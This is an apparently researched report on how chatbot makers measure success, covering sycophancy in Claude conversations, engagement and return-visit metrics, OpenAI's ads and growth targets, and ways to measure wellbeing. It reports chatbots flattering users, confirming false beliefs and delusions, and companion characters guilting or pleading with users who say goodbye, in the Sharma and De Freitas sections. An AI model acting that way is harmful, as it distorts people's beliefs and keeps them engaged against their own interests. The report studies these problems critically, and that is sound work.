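Experiments can't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This can seldom be seen directly in a transcript, so they measured the *potential* for it. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort reality if the chatbot confirms a delusion or gives made-up information.

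To protect users' privacy, the researchers had software read the conversations. One Claude model screened out those with little relevance, and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort reality. Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of something the user already believed, and outright invention was rare.

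About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Because software development made up about 40% of use, a developer that looked only at average answer quality would give more weight to code than to the personal conversations where the risk is highest.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a different set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether they involved distorted beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions that users handed over to the chatbot.

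Among users who showed signs of actual harm, low ratings signaled the problem only when users had noticed it. Conversations in which users adopted a false belief also got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

These comparisons are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. Each rating also applied to the whole conversation rather than to a single answer. The grading could explain part of the link too. If a user enthusiastically accepts every suggestion, the software is more likely to grade the conversation as a surrender of judgement, and the user is probably more likely to give a thumbs-up. The grades are also rough. They were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time, but one level can be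 the difference between mild and moderate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, and used a preference model to select the answers it rated highest. The selection reflects the model's ratings more strongly when there are more candidates. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen with the number of candidates, but it hardly changed.

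This result suggests that training on human preferences need not make a chatbot more flattering. The preference model rewarded honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it didn't share the bias in the raw thumbs ratings. But it didn't reduce flattery either, so a developer that relied on it would keep whatever tendency to flatter the chatbot already had. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

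The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. One explanation they consider is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people give feedback about mistakes and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. This would also change what models learn from thumbs ratings. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of an early model's answers, users choose 80 times because the other answer contains an error and 20 times because the chosen answer flatters them. If a later model makes a quarter as many errors, errors would decide only 20 choices, while flattery would still decide 20. Flattery's share of the signal would rise from a fifth to half without any change in users' tastes.

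### Whether users are the best judges

Critics could object that all this research replaces users' judgement with the researchers'. People know their own lives, and someone who asks for comfort after a bad day may want only comfort. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), Google researchers who criticise short-term feedback in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also warn of paternalism, because ideas of wellbeing differ between people and cultures.

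The objection is strongest when the user is judging her own goals, and weaker when she asks a question whose answer she doesn't know. The woman who asks whether she treated her sister unfairly wants a second opinion. A chatbot that flatters her doesn't give her one, and doesn't tell her so. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who can't tell that they were flattered can't have chosen flattery over a candid answer.

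The sister also has an interest in the answer, but she never gets to rate it. Even if each user judged her own interests perfectly, her approval would not reflect the interests of the people she quarrels with. In *Position*, which argues for chatbots that serve long-term wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly note that developers optimise for the current user's satisfaction, while effects on others remain mostly invisible.

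One proposal for avoiding paternalism is to let users decide how much a chatbot challenges them. Companies would offer at least one mode designed for long-term wellbeing that users could choose. Users could ask the chatbot to carry out a request, think through a problem with them, or coach and challenge them. It would have to justify any disagreement, and users could overrule it. The chatbot would then be judged by users' stated goals rather than their reactions to each answer. But the people most drawn to flattery may be the least likely to choose coaching.

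In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman had decided to accommodate these users, and customers could choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

The fact that users missed the old model is evidence that it mattered to them, but they may have missed it because it helped them or because they had become attached to it. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people valued the app less after four weeks without it, so OpenAI could have learned more by asking the same users again some weeks after the change. Even then, those who complained wouldn't represent everyone who had used GPT-4o.

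Users may also have missed the chatbot's warmth more than its agreement, and a developer can separate the two. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly and a neutral tone. Tone did not significantly affect whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship, but agreement had a large effect. If this holds over months of use, a chatbot could stay friendly and still tell people when they are wrong. Making it colder would do little good if it kept agreeing with them. However, the experiment tested only a single written reply, and friendliness may matter more as people grow attached to the chatbot.

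### Feedback gathered later

A chatbot could also ask people about its advice after they have seen the consequences. Anderson and colleagues propose judging chatbots by outcomes such as regret and progress towards users' goals, over a series of conversations. The ratings of Claude offer some support for this, because people who regretted a message had already stopped approving of the advice.

Later feedback is a practical way to choose between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose users are asked a month after getting advice whether it served them well, and 70% of those who used a candid version say yes, compared with 65% of those who used a flattering one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a team needs about 1,400 replies for each version. If only one person in ten replies, it has to ask 14,000 users of each. A company with hundreds of millions of users can do this easily,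 and random assignment balances out other events in people's lives. The main drawback is that each test takes a month longer.

Training is harder, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. By the time a user reports that she regrets falling out with her sister, she may have had fifty conversations with the chatbot, talked to her mother and changed jobs. Her report doesn't show which answer contributed to the quarrel, if any did. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers therefore train on signals that are plentiful and immediate, even when they care about something else. Denton and colleagues add that evidence from long studies usually arrives too late to influence a model's training.

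A developer could train a model to predict the later replies, just as Facebook and YouTube predict answers to their surveys. The developer would then have a score for every chatbot answer immediately. But one platform's predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with what people said about individual posts, and an opinion about a month of advice is probably harder to predict. Optimising strongly for such a weak prediction could repeat the original error. Anderson and Denton and their colleagues offer proposals, but neither group reports training a chatbot this way.

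People who never discover a mistake won't report it, even in a survey a month later. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, and some had already ended relationships or lost money. They might still say they were satisfied, so a developer would also need evidence that doesn't depend on users' opinions, such as a check of whether the chatbot's claims were true.

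Companies can also choose a later measure because it is convenient. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems went through this change years ago. When platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, many turned to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product.

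## Time spent and return visits in assistants and companion apps

### OpenAI's two signs

A company that judges its product by continued use still has to decide whether it wants long visits or frequent ones. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that less time spent is often "a sign it worked", while more return visits are good. The word "often" means that whether less time is good depends on whether the user got what she came for, but OpenAI attached no such condition to return visits.

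A product can do better on both measures without helping anyone more. Suppose a user needs half an hour of help with a tax form. One version of a chatbot gets her through the form in a single visit. Another stops after each third of the form and suggests carrying on tomorrow, so she makes three ten-minute visits over three days. Her average visit is shorter and she is active on more days, but she finishes the form two days later. The team would have to count finished forms to see that the second version is worse.

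Return visits also depend on how often a need comes up. Someone who has a blood test once a year needs one visit a year to understand it, however good the explanation is. A daily return rate is therefore higher for uses that people repeat every day, such as drafting emails or chatting. The rate can even fall when the product improves. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT's agent can book an appointment or summarise an inbox while users are elsewhere, so they may get more done and open the app less.

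With the statement, OpenAI introduced a pop-up to ask users in long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the share of users who leave after seeing the pop-up could help OpenAI identify which long sessions should count negatively.

### Useful, habitual and compulsive returns

Three people might each open a chatbot on 20 days in a month. A nurse uses it to translate instructions for patients, a commuter opens it whenever he sits down on the train, and a student talks to a companion character late into the night. Their return rates are identical, so distinguishing between these uses requires other information.

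| | Nurse | Commuter | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a visit | A patient who speaks little English | Sitting down on the train | Feeling lonely or restless |
| If the service fails for a day | She uses another translator | He reads the news | He is upset and keeps trying to log in |
| Attempts to cut down | None | One, which succeeded easily | He deletes the app and reinstalls it |
| Effect on the rest of life | Her patients know what to do | Little | He loses sleep and sees less of his friends |

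The company's logs contain some of this, such as reinstallations, use at three in the morning and repeated logins during an outage. The company would have to ask users about the rest. It could also help identify habit by turning off notifications for a random group of users. If they return less often but complete just as many tasks, the lost visits probably weren't very useful to them.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. They looked for signs of compulsive use drawn from research on behavioural addiction, including *withdrawal* (distress when use stops), *conflict* (use that interferes with other activities) and *relapse* (failed attempts to cut down). UBC News' summary of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, quotes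 one user as writing, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Anyone who counts every return as a sign of usefulness would include this user's returns. In 28 entries, users rated an attempt to stop or cut down, calling it helpful in 13 and unhelpful in 15.

Most of the cases the researchers classified by type involved roleplay (125) or attachment to a character (86), but 13 involved people who couldn't stop asking questions, some of whom told themselves they were being productive. Compulsive return visits can therefore look like ordinary use of an assistant, even to the user.

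The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so their figures don't show how common it is. Other researchers doubt that there is enough evidence of harm to call it addiction. Whether or not it is addiction, continued use by someone who keeps trying and failing to leave is poor evidence that the product is useful.

### The "Code Orange" of October 2025

When Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used it, some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure, and it counted in favour of HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked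 to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The account comes from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

The number of daily active users depends on how many people use the product and how often each person uses it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If the average user opened it on 3.5 days a week (an invented figure), ChatGPT had 400 million users on an average day, and the goal required another 20 million. OpenAI could reach it by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by getting each existing user to open ChatGPT on one extra day about every six weeks, which hardly anyone would notice.

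The goal is consistent with OpenAI's August statement, which kept return visits as a sign of success. But the statement said only that OpenAI pays attention to them, while the memo made them a target with a deadline. If people were staying away because the new model was cold or unhelpful, fixing that would help them and move OpenAI toward its target. OpenAI could also have reached the target by restoring some of the validation it had removed for safety, and the number of daily users wouldn't show which it had done.

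That number also wouldn't reveal much about the people at greatest risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They write that some users spent many hours a day with the chatbot, every day. Each of those days added one to the count of active users, the same as a day with a single two-minute question about a blood test.

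OpenAI's analysis found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people. Even if all of them used ChatGPT every day and then quit at once, the hypothetical total of 400 million daily users would fall by only 0.3%. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", but a count of daily users also includes people whose engagement is unhealthy.

### Advertising and the cost of an answer

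In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free tier and cheapest paid tier. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the pledge "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises to put users' trust and experience before revenue. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the promise about time harder to maintain than the promises to keep ads out of answers and protect users' data.

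OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began on 9 February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policies and pricing at OpenAI, resigned that day over the ads. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she wrote that reporting suggested OpenAI already optimised for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". Her essay adds little independent evidence about how OpenAI trains its models, because she cites reporting and calls the method only likely.

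OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports low ad dismissal rates and no effect on "consumer trust metrics", which it doesn't define. Low dismissal rates may mean that people find the ads relevant or that they have stopped noticing them. The post's paragraph on long-term value omits the pledge about time, but the post refers to the January principles, so the omission isn't a withdrawal.

The pledge matters because the way a company earns revenue affects whether it wants people to use its product for longer or shorter periods. A subscriber pays the same however much she uses the product, but every answer costs the company money to compute. Suppose she pays $20 a month and each answer costs one cent. The company keeps $17 if she asks for 300 answers and loses $5 if she asks for 2,500. It wants her to come back often enough to renew, but gains nothing from keeping her for hours. The signs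 OpenAI published in August 2025 may be right for users, but a company that cared only about its computing bill could also have chosen them.

Advertising adds revenue for each answer, since OpenAI charges advertisers by the view or by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales document that offered a thousand views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price. At $15, each view earns 1.5 cents, so if one answer in five carries an ad, the average answer earns 0.3 cents, compared with 1.2 cents at the launch price. If each answer costs a cent to produce, extra use was profitable at the launch price but loses money at the discount. Whether OpenAI gains from longer use therefore depends on ad prices and computing costs, both of which can change quickly. The cost of answers already affects what OpenAI offers users, since people on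 the free tier can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

When advertisers pay by the click, companies earn more from conversations about things to buy than from longer conversations. Even so, forecasts of advertising revenue assume much more use. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* describes a model by the analysts New Street Research in which chats that carry ads rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030. Their share of all chats rises only from 20% to 28%, so total chats would have to grow about sixfold. New users could supply part of that growth, and the forecast is not OpenAI's plan.

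MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* gives the target as $2.5 billion and quotes an OpenAI executive saying the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. Under its pledge about time, OpenAI can still pursue the target by increasing visits.

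### What Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta count

Anthropic is more suspicious of return visits than OpenAI is. *Claude is a space to think*, its post on why Claude will carry no ads, argues that ads would give the company a reason to maximise both the time people spend and how often they return. The post says these metrics "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", because the most useful exchange may be a short one that needs no follow-up. It doesn't name a metric that Anthropic uses instead. Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it too earns more from people who keep coming back, and it has a commercial interest in criticising a rival's ads.

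Microsoft makes a similar promise about its assistant Copilot, that it is "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". In an earlier Reuters article from April 2025, *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says he focuses his team on the rate of successful sessions and describes time spent as a crude proxy for quality from an earlier era. Microsoft also tracked daily and weekly users and how intensively they used Copilot.

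The rate of successful sessions is closer to what users want, but it depends on how success is defined. If each third of the tax form counts as a success, the chatbot that spreads the work over three days gets three successes instead of one. It is also unclear whether Copilot still uses the metric. Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (March 2026) placed Copilot under an executive who had led product and growth at Microsoft AI and previously worked at Snap, while Suleyman concentrated on building models.

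Meta's researchers have published the heart metric described earlier, which they chose partly because it predicted whether new users would stay active.

### Training a companion for longer conversations

In a companion app the conversation is the product, so a short visit is less likely to indicate success. Someone who wants company for an evening gets it by talking, and this may ease her loneliness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that companion apps tend to have long sessions but lose many of their users over time.

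*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Chai, one of these apps, to raise both numbers. Its chatbot was a small language model trained further on novels. For each user message, the model wrote four possible replies, a second program scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. Chai had trained the second program on its logs to predict how users would react.

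The researchers compared three versions of the scoring program. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether she would accept the reply without pressing a button for another, and the third whether she would do both. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without scoring.

| Predicted reaction | Messages per conversation | New users still active on day 30 |
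|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. The version trained to avoid replies that people rejected brought back about twice as many extra users but barely lengthened their conversations. Conversation length and return visits can therefore respond quite differently to the same kind of training, which is a reason to measure them separately.

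In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. The paper is an unfinished draft, with an X in place of several figures, and the models are far weaker than those of 2026. More importantly, it doesn't measure how the conversations affected users. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and return because they enjoy the replies. That may often be true, but the experiments don't test it.

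Computing costs also limited Chai. Generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer but would have quadrupled the cost, so the researchers stayed with four.

### Replies to a goodbye

A user who says goodbye has signaled that she intends to leave, so any messages she sends afterward need to be interpreted differently from those she sent before. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the most engaged ones.

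They then tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. On each app, test accounts run by GPT-4o held 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something she would miss or ignored her goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, or 37.4% for the five apps together. Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

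The audit doesn't show why the characters wrote what they did. A company might have instructed them to keep users from leaving, or they might have learned to do so through training for engagement. Users also created many of the characters on Character.ai, and may have wanted them to be clingy. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, yet their rates were the two highest and the lowest of the five.

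To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then choose a farewell to send. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

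| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers found that curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger led people to answer the pushier replies. In a sample of participants who wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. A metric that counts messages would record all of these as engagement.

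A company worried about losing users might avoid having a character grab people by the arm, because that reply made them much more inclined to quit. It would have no such reason to avoid "one more thing", which kept people in the conversation longest and left them about as inclined to quit as a neutral goodbye did. A team that used retention as a guardrail could easily approve that reply.

These are short-term results from paid participants whom the researchers told to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Nobody tracked whether they used a companion app more or less afterwards. A better measure for a product team would be whether users can leave after saying goodbye once.

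Character.AI also appeals to emotion when users try to delete their accounts. Shen and colleagues document a pop-up warning users that they will lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". A warning about permanent deletion is useful, but it could simply list what would disappear. Because the pop-up is part of the app's interface, the company can't attribute the wording to a character's improvised reply. One user called it "weirdly manipulative" and worried about its effect on children. If a team tested such wording and counted every cancelled deletion as a success, it would record a positive result for people who had just tried to leave permanently.

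### Questions and rules from regulators

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test the chatbots for harm before and after release. The Commission issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

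California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, addresses time spent directly, but only for minors. Companies must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours of continuous conversation, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A teenager who talks to a character for two and a half hours every night may never see the reminder. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the law doesn't require them to report time spent or return visits.

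## Instruments for measuring wellbeing in AI products

A company can't tell from time spent or return visits how its users' lives are going. To find out, it can ask users directly, search their conversations for signs of trouble, or test how its chatbot answers people in difficulty. Each method produces a number, but the company first has to define wellbeing.

### Four meanings of wellbeing

Wellbeing can mean how a person feels, how satisfied they are with their life, how well they function and get on with other people, or how much progress they make on their own goals. Anderson and colleagues use the word for how people function over the long term, as distinct from their mood. They point out that a woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, and that a smoker can enjoy smoking and disdain the habit. People also get used to improvements, so a lift in mood may not last.

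Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody, to train as a pharmacist. She spends two hours every evening with a companion character, which chats with her and tests her on the day's lectures. After three months, her situation looks like this:

| Meaning of wellbeing | What has happened | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | She no longer dreads the evenings | Better |
| Life satisfaction | She says her life is no closer to the one she wants | None |
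| Functioning and relationships | Her classmates have stopped inviting her out | Worse |
| Progress on her own goals | She has passed her exams | Better |

Depending on which of these meanings it used, the company could accurately report that the app had improved her life, harmed it or made no difference. An update that made the character encourage her to go out might spoil a few evenings and look like a failure in that week's survey of feelings. The company could combine all four meanings in one score, but someone would then have to choose the weights, as in the ranking formula of a social feed.

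### Who chooses the target

The trainee may find her classmates dull and prefer to make friends after she qualifies. A company that trains the character to urge her to go out replaces her idea of a good life with its own, though it knows much less about her classmates than she does. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that wellbeing is a contested idea, that a chatbot's disagreement can become coercive, and that people tend to resist heavy-handed guidance.

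They reply that a company can't avoid choosing what its chatbot will encourage. Training it on approval or engagement makes that choice too, even if the company never calls it a view about wellbeing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks approval is neutral, but it doesn't show that wellbeing is the better target. Approval has the clear advantage that users supply it themselves. Someone else defines wellbeing, and the definition may contain that person's views about how others should live.

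Anderson and colleagues concede that even the opt-in mode described earlier doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and the wording of the choice still influence what people choose. They propose that companies disclose what each mode optimises for and submit these design choices to audits. Another objection is that a company can only learn about people's long-term wellbeing by asking about their private lives, which could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues would keep such questions voluntary and few. Making them voluntary leaves the sample less representative, because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

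A company can also use wellbeing only as a guardrail, rejecting an update that makes users lonelier but not training the chatbot to improve their social lives. This is less paternalistic because the company only has to agree with its users that loneliness is bad, but it still needs a way to measure loneliness.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that people answer about themselves, and researchers turn the answers into a score. The table describes four common questionnaires and includes a paraphrase of a typical question from each.

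| Questionnaire | Typical question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (version 3) | How often do you feel you have nobody to turn to? | 20 answers from 1 to 4, for a total of 20 to 80; higher is lonelier |
| WHO-5 | In the past two weeks, how much of the time did you wake up rested? | 5 answers from 0 to 5; the total times 4 gives 0 to 100 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Do you agree that you would change almost nothing if you could live your life again? | 5 answers from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35; 20 is neutral |
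| PERMA Profiler | How often do you lose track of time while doing something you enjoy? | 23 answers from 0 to 10; separate averages for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment |

On nine of the UCLA questions, such as how often someone feels close to people, a higher answer means less loneliness. Researchers have to reverse these answers before adding them up. Forgetting to do so is the same kind of coding error as omitting the minus sign on crashes in a product metric.

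The questionnaires cover different meanings of wellbeing. The WHO-5 mostly measures feelings and energy. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures how a person judges her life as a whole, and the UCLA scale measures her connections with other people. The PERMA Profiler covers several meanings, including progress towards goals. Over her three months, the trainee's WHO-5 score might rise from 36 to 60 while her life satisfaction stays at 17 and her loneliness rises from 44 to 52. If the company used only the WHO-5, it would see a large improvement and miss the other two results.

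Anderson and colleagues recommend the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale for studies of chatbots, alongside outcomes specific to the decision or behaviour in question. Someone who asked for advice about a quarrel with her sister could report whether they are speaking. Her answer is more likely to show an effect of the advice than a rating of her whole life, which also depends on her health, job and rent.

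Whether absorption is a good sign can depend on what the person was doing. On the PERMA Profiler, losing track of time raises the score for engagement, which counts as part of flourishing. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), which tests how chatbots respond to people who treat them as companions, classes losing oneself in a conversation with a chatbot as a sign of emotional investment. Both readings are reasonable, since a student absorbed in a statistics problem and a student who can't leave a roleplay would give the same answer.

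General questionnaires don't mention chatbots, so researchers have also written scales for chatbot dependence. People typically rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that they have tried and failed to use the chatbot less, feel uneasy when they can't use it, or neglect other things because of it. The score is the total or the average. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately from loneliness and time with real people, which makes sense because someone can become less lonely and more dependent at the same time.

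Not every such item describes a problem. Someone might feel uneasy without a chatbot in the same way that many happily married people would feel uneasy without their spouse, or that people who need glasses would feel uneasy without them. Failed attempts to cut down and neglected duties are clearer signs of a problem, so a total that adds all the answers together can give the same score to a contented heavy user and a person in trouble. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* questions whether research has yet shown either "attachment" or "addiction" to chatbots. If that doubt is right, a high score shows only that someone agreed with the statements.

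Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* summarises a study in which people who depended on chatbots reported more depression and anxiety. But dependence had no significant overall association with mental wellbeing, and people who mainly used chatbots to look things up reported more favourable outcomes. A team therefore can't measure wellbeing by simply reversing a dependence score.

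All these questionnaires rely on people who are willing to answer and can see what is happening to them. They miss users who have left and users who are too unwell to fill in a form. Other users may sincerely report that they are flourishing because a chatbot has convinced them that they have made a great discovery.

### Classifiers run over conversations

A company can measure wellbeing without asking users by running a *classifier*, a program that reads and labels conversations, over their chats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimates of this kind.

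| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI defined the categories in written guides that it calls taxonomies, and outside clinicians reviewed them. The mental health guide covers signs of psychosis and mania as well as milder signals, such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it considered the most acute form of depression already covered by its work on suicide. For suicide, OpenAI counts only explicit signs in its figure for users, but its figure for messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. The emotional reliance guide distinguishes healthy engagement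 from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

The last definition is sensible, but most of what it describes happens outside the chat. The trainee's conversations contain two hours of friendly talk and some questions about drug interactions. Unless she mentions the invitations she turned down, a classifier has no evidence that the character has taken the place of other people in her life. Someone who talks just as much and complains about her friends is easier to flag, even if she sees them every weekend.

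Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, who work mostly in psychiatry, raise a more general objection in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. They argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar things when one is agitated and the other calm. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts seem cut off from reality may endanger no one. A better classifier would not solve this, because the information isn't in the text. Morrin and colleagues would also ask people how certain they feel after a conversation, how strongly they want to continue it and how they slept that night.

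Counting users and counting messages can give different impressions. Signs of attachment appear in 0.03% of ChatGPT messages and among 0.15% of users. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would contain such signs. If they sent ten times as many, it would be about one in fifty. The same figures could therefore describe people who often show attachment or very heavy users who occasionally do.

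Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts the number of people with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000 a week, compared with the 1.2 million mentioned earlier who show signs of attachment. These numbers are large enough to matter whatever the cause, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year, because the same 1.2 million people might show signs of attachment every week, or a largely different group might. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

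### Finding rare cases

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. Let p be the share of users who really have the condition, s the share of true cases that the classifier catches (its *sensitivity*), and f the share of other users it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged users who are true cases = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant on a chatbot, the classifier catches 90% of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users there are 150 true cases, and the classifier flags 135 of them. It also flags about 999 of the other 99,850 users. Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users, or 12%, are true cases.

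The false-alarm rate has the most influence on this result:

| False-alarm rate | Users flagged per 100,000 | True cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,134 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 235 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 145 | 93% |

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly. It doesn't publish the classifier's false-alarm rate or explain how the estimates account for it.

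An analyst who knows s and f can correct for the errors by working backwards from the share of users flagged:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the classifier flags 1.13% of users, and the formula recovers the true 0.15%. But the analyst needs to know f very precisely. If f is really 1%, she will get 0.26% if she believes it is 0.9%, and 0.04% if she believes it is 1.1%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can make the problem look almost twice as common as it is, or about a quarter as common.

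False alarms also hide improvements. Suppose an update halves the number of reliant users, from 150 to 75 per 100,000. The number of users the classifier flags will fall by only 6%, from about 1,134 to 1,067, because nearly all the flags are false both before and after the update. A team that tracked the number of flags might conclude that the update had achieved little.

A common remedy is to have a second, stronger classifier check what the first one flags. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 122 of the 135 true cases and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 92% of the remaining users would be true cases. But the company would miss 28 of the original 150 true cases instead of 15. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, both classifiers may wrongly flag a novelist who asks for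 help with a lovesick character.

The precision a company needs depends on what it does with the flag. Suggesting a break to eight people when one of them needs it does little harm, but calling an emergency contact for all eight could do considerable harm.

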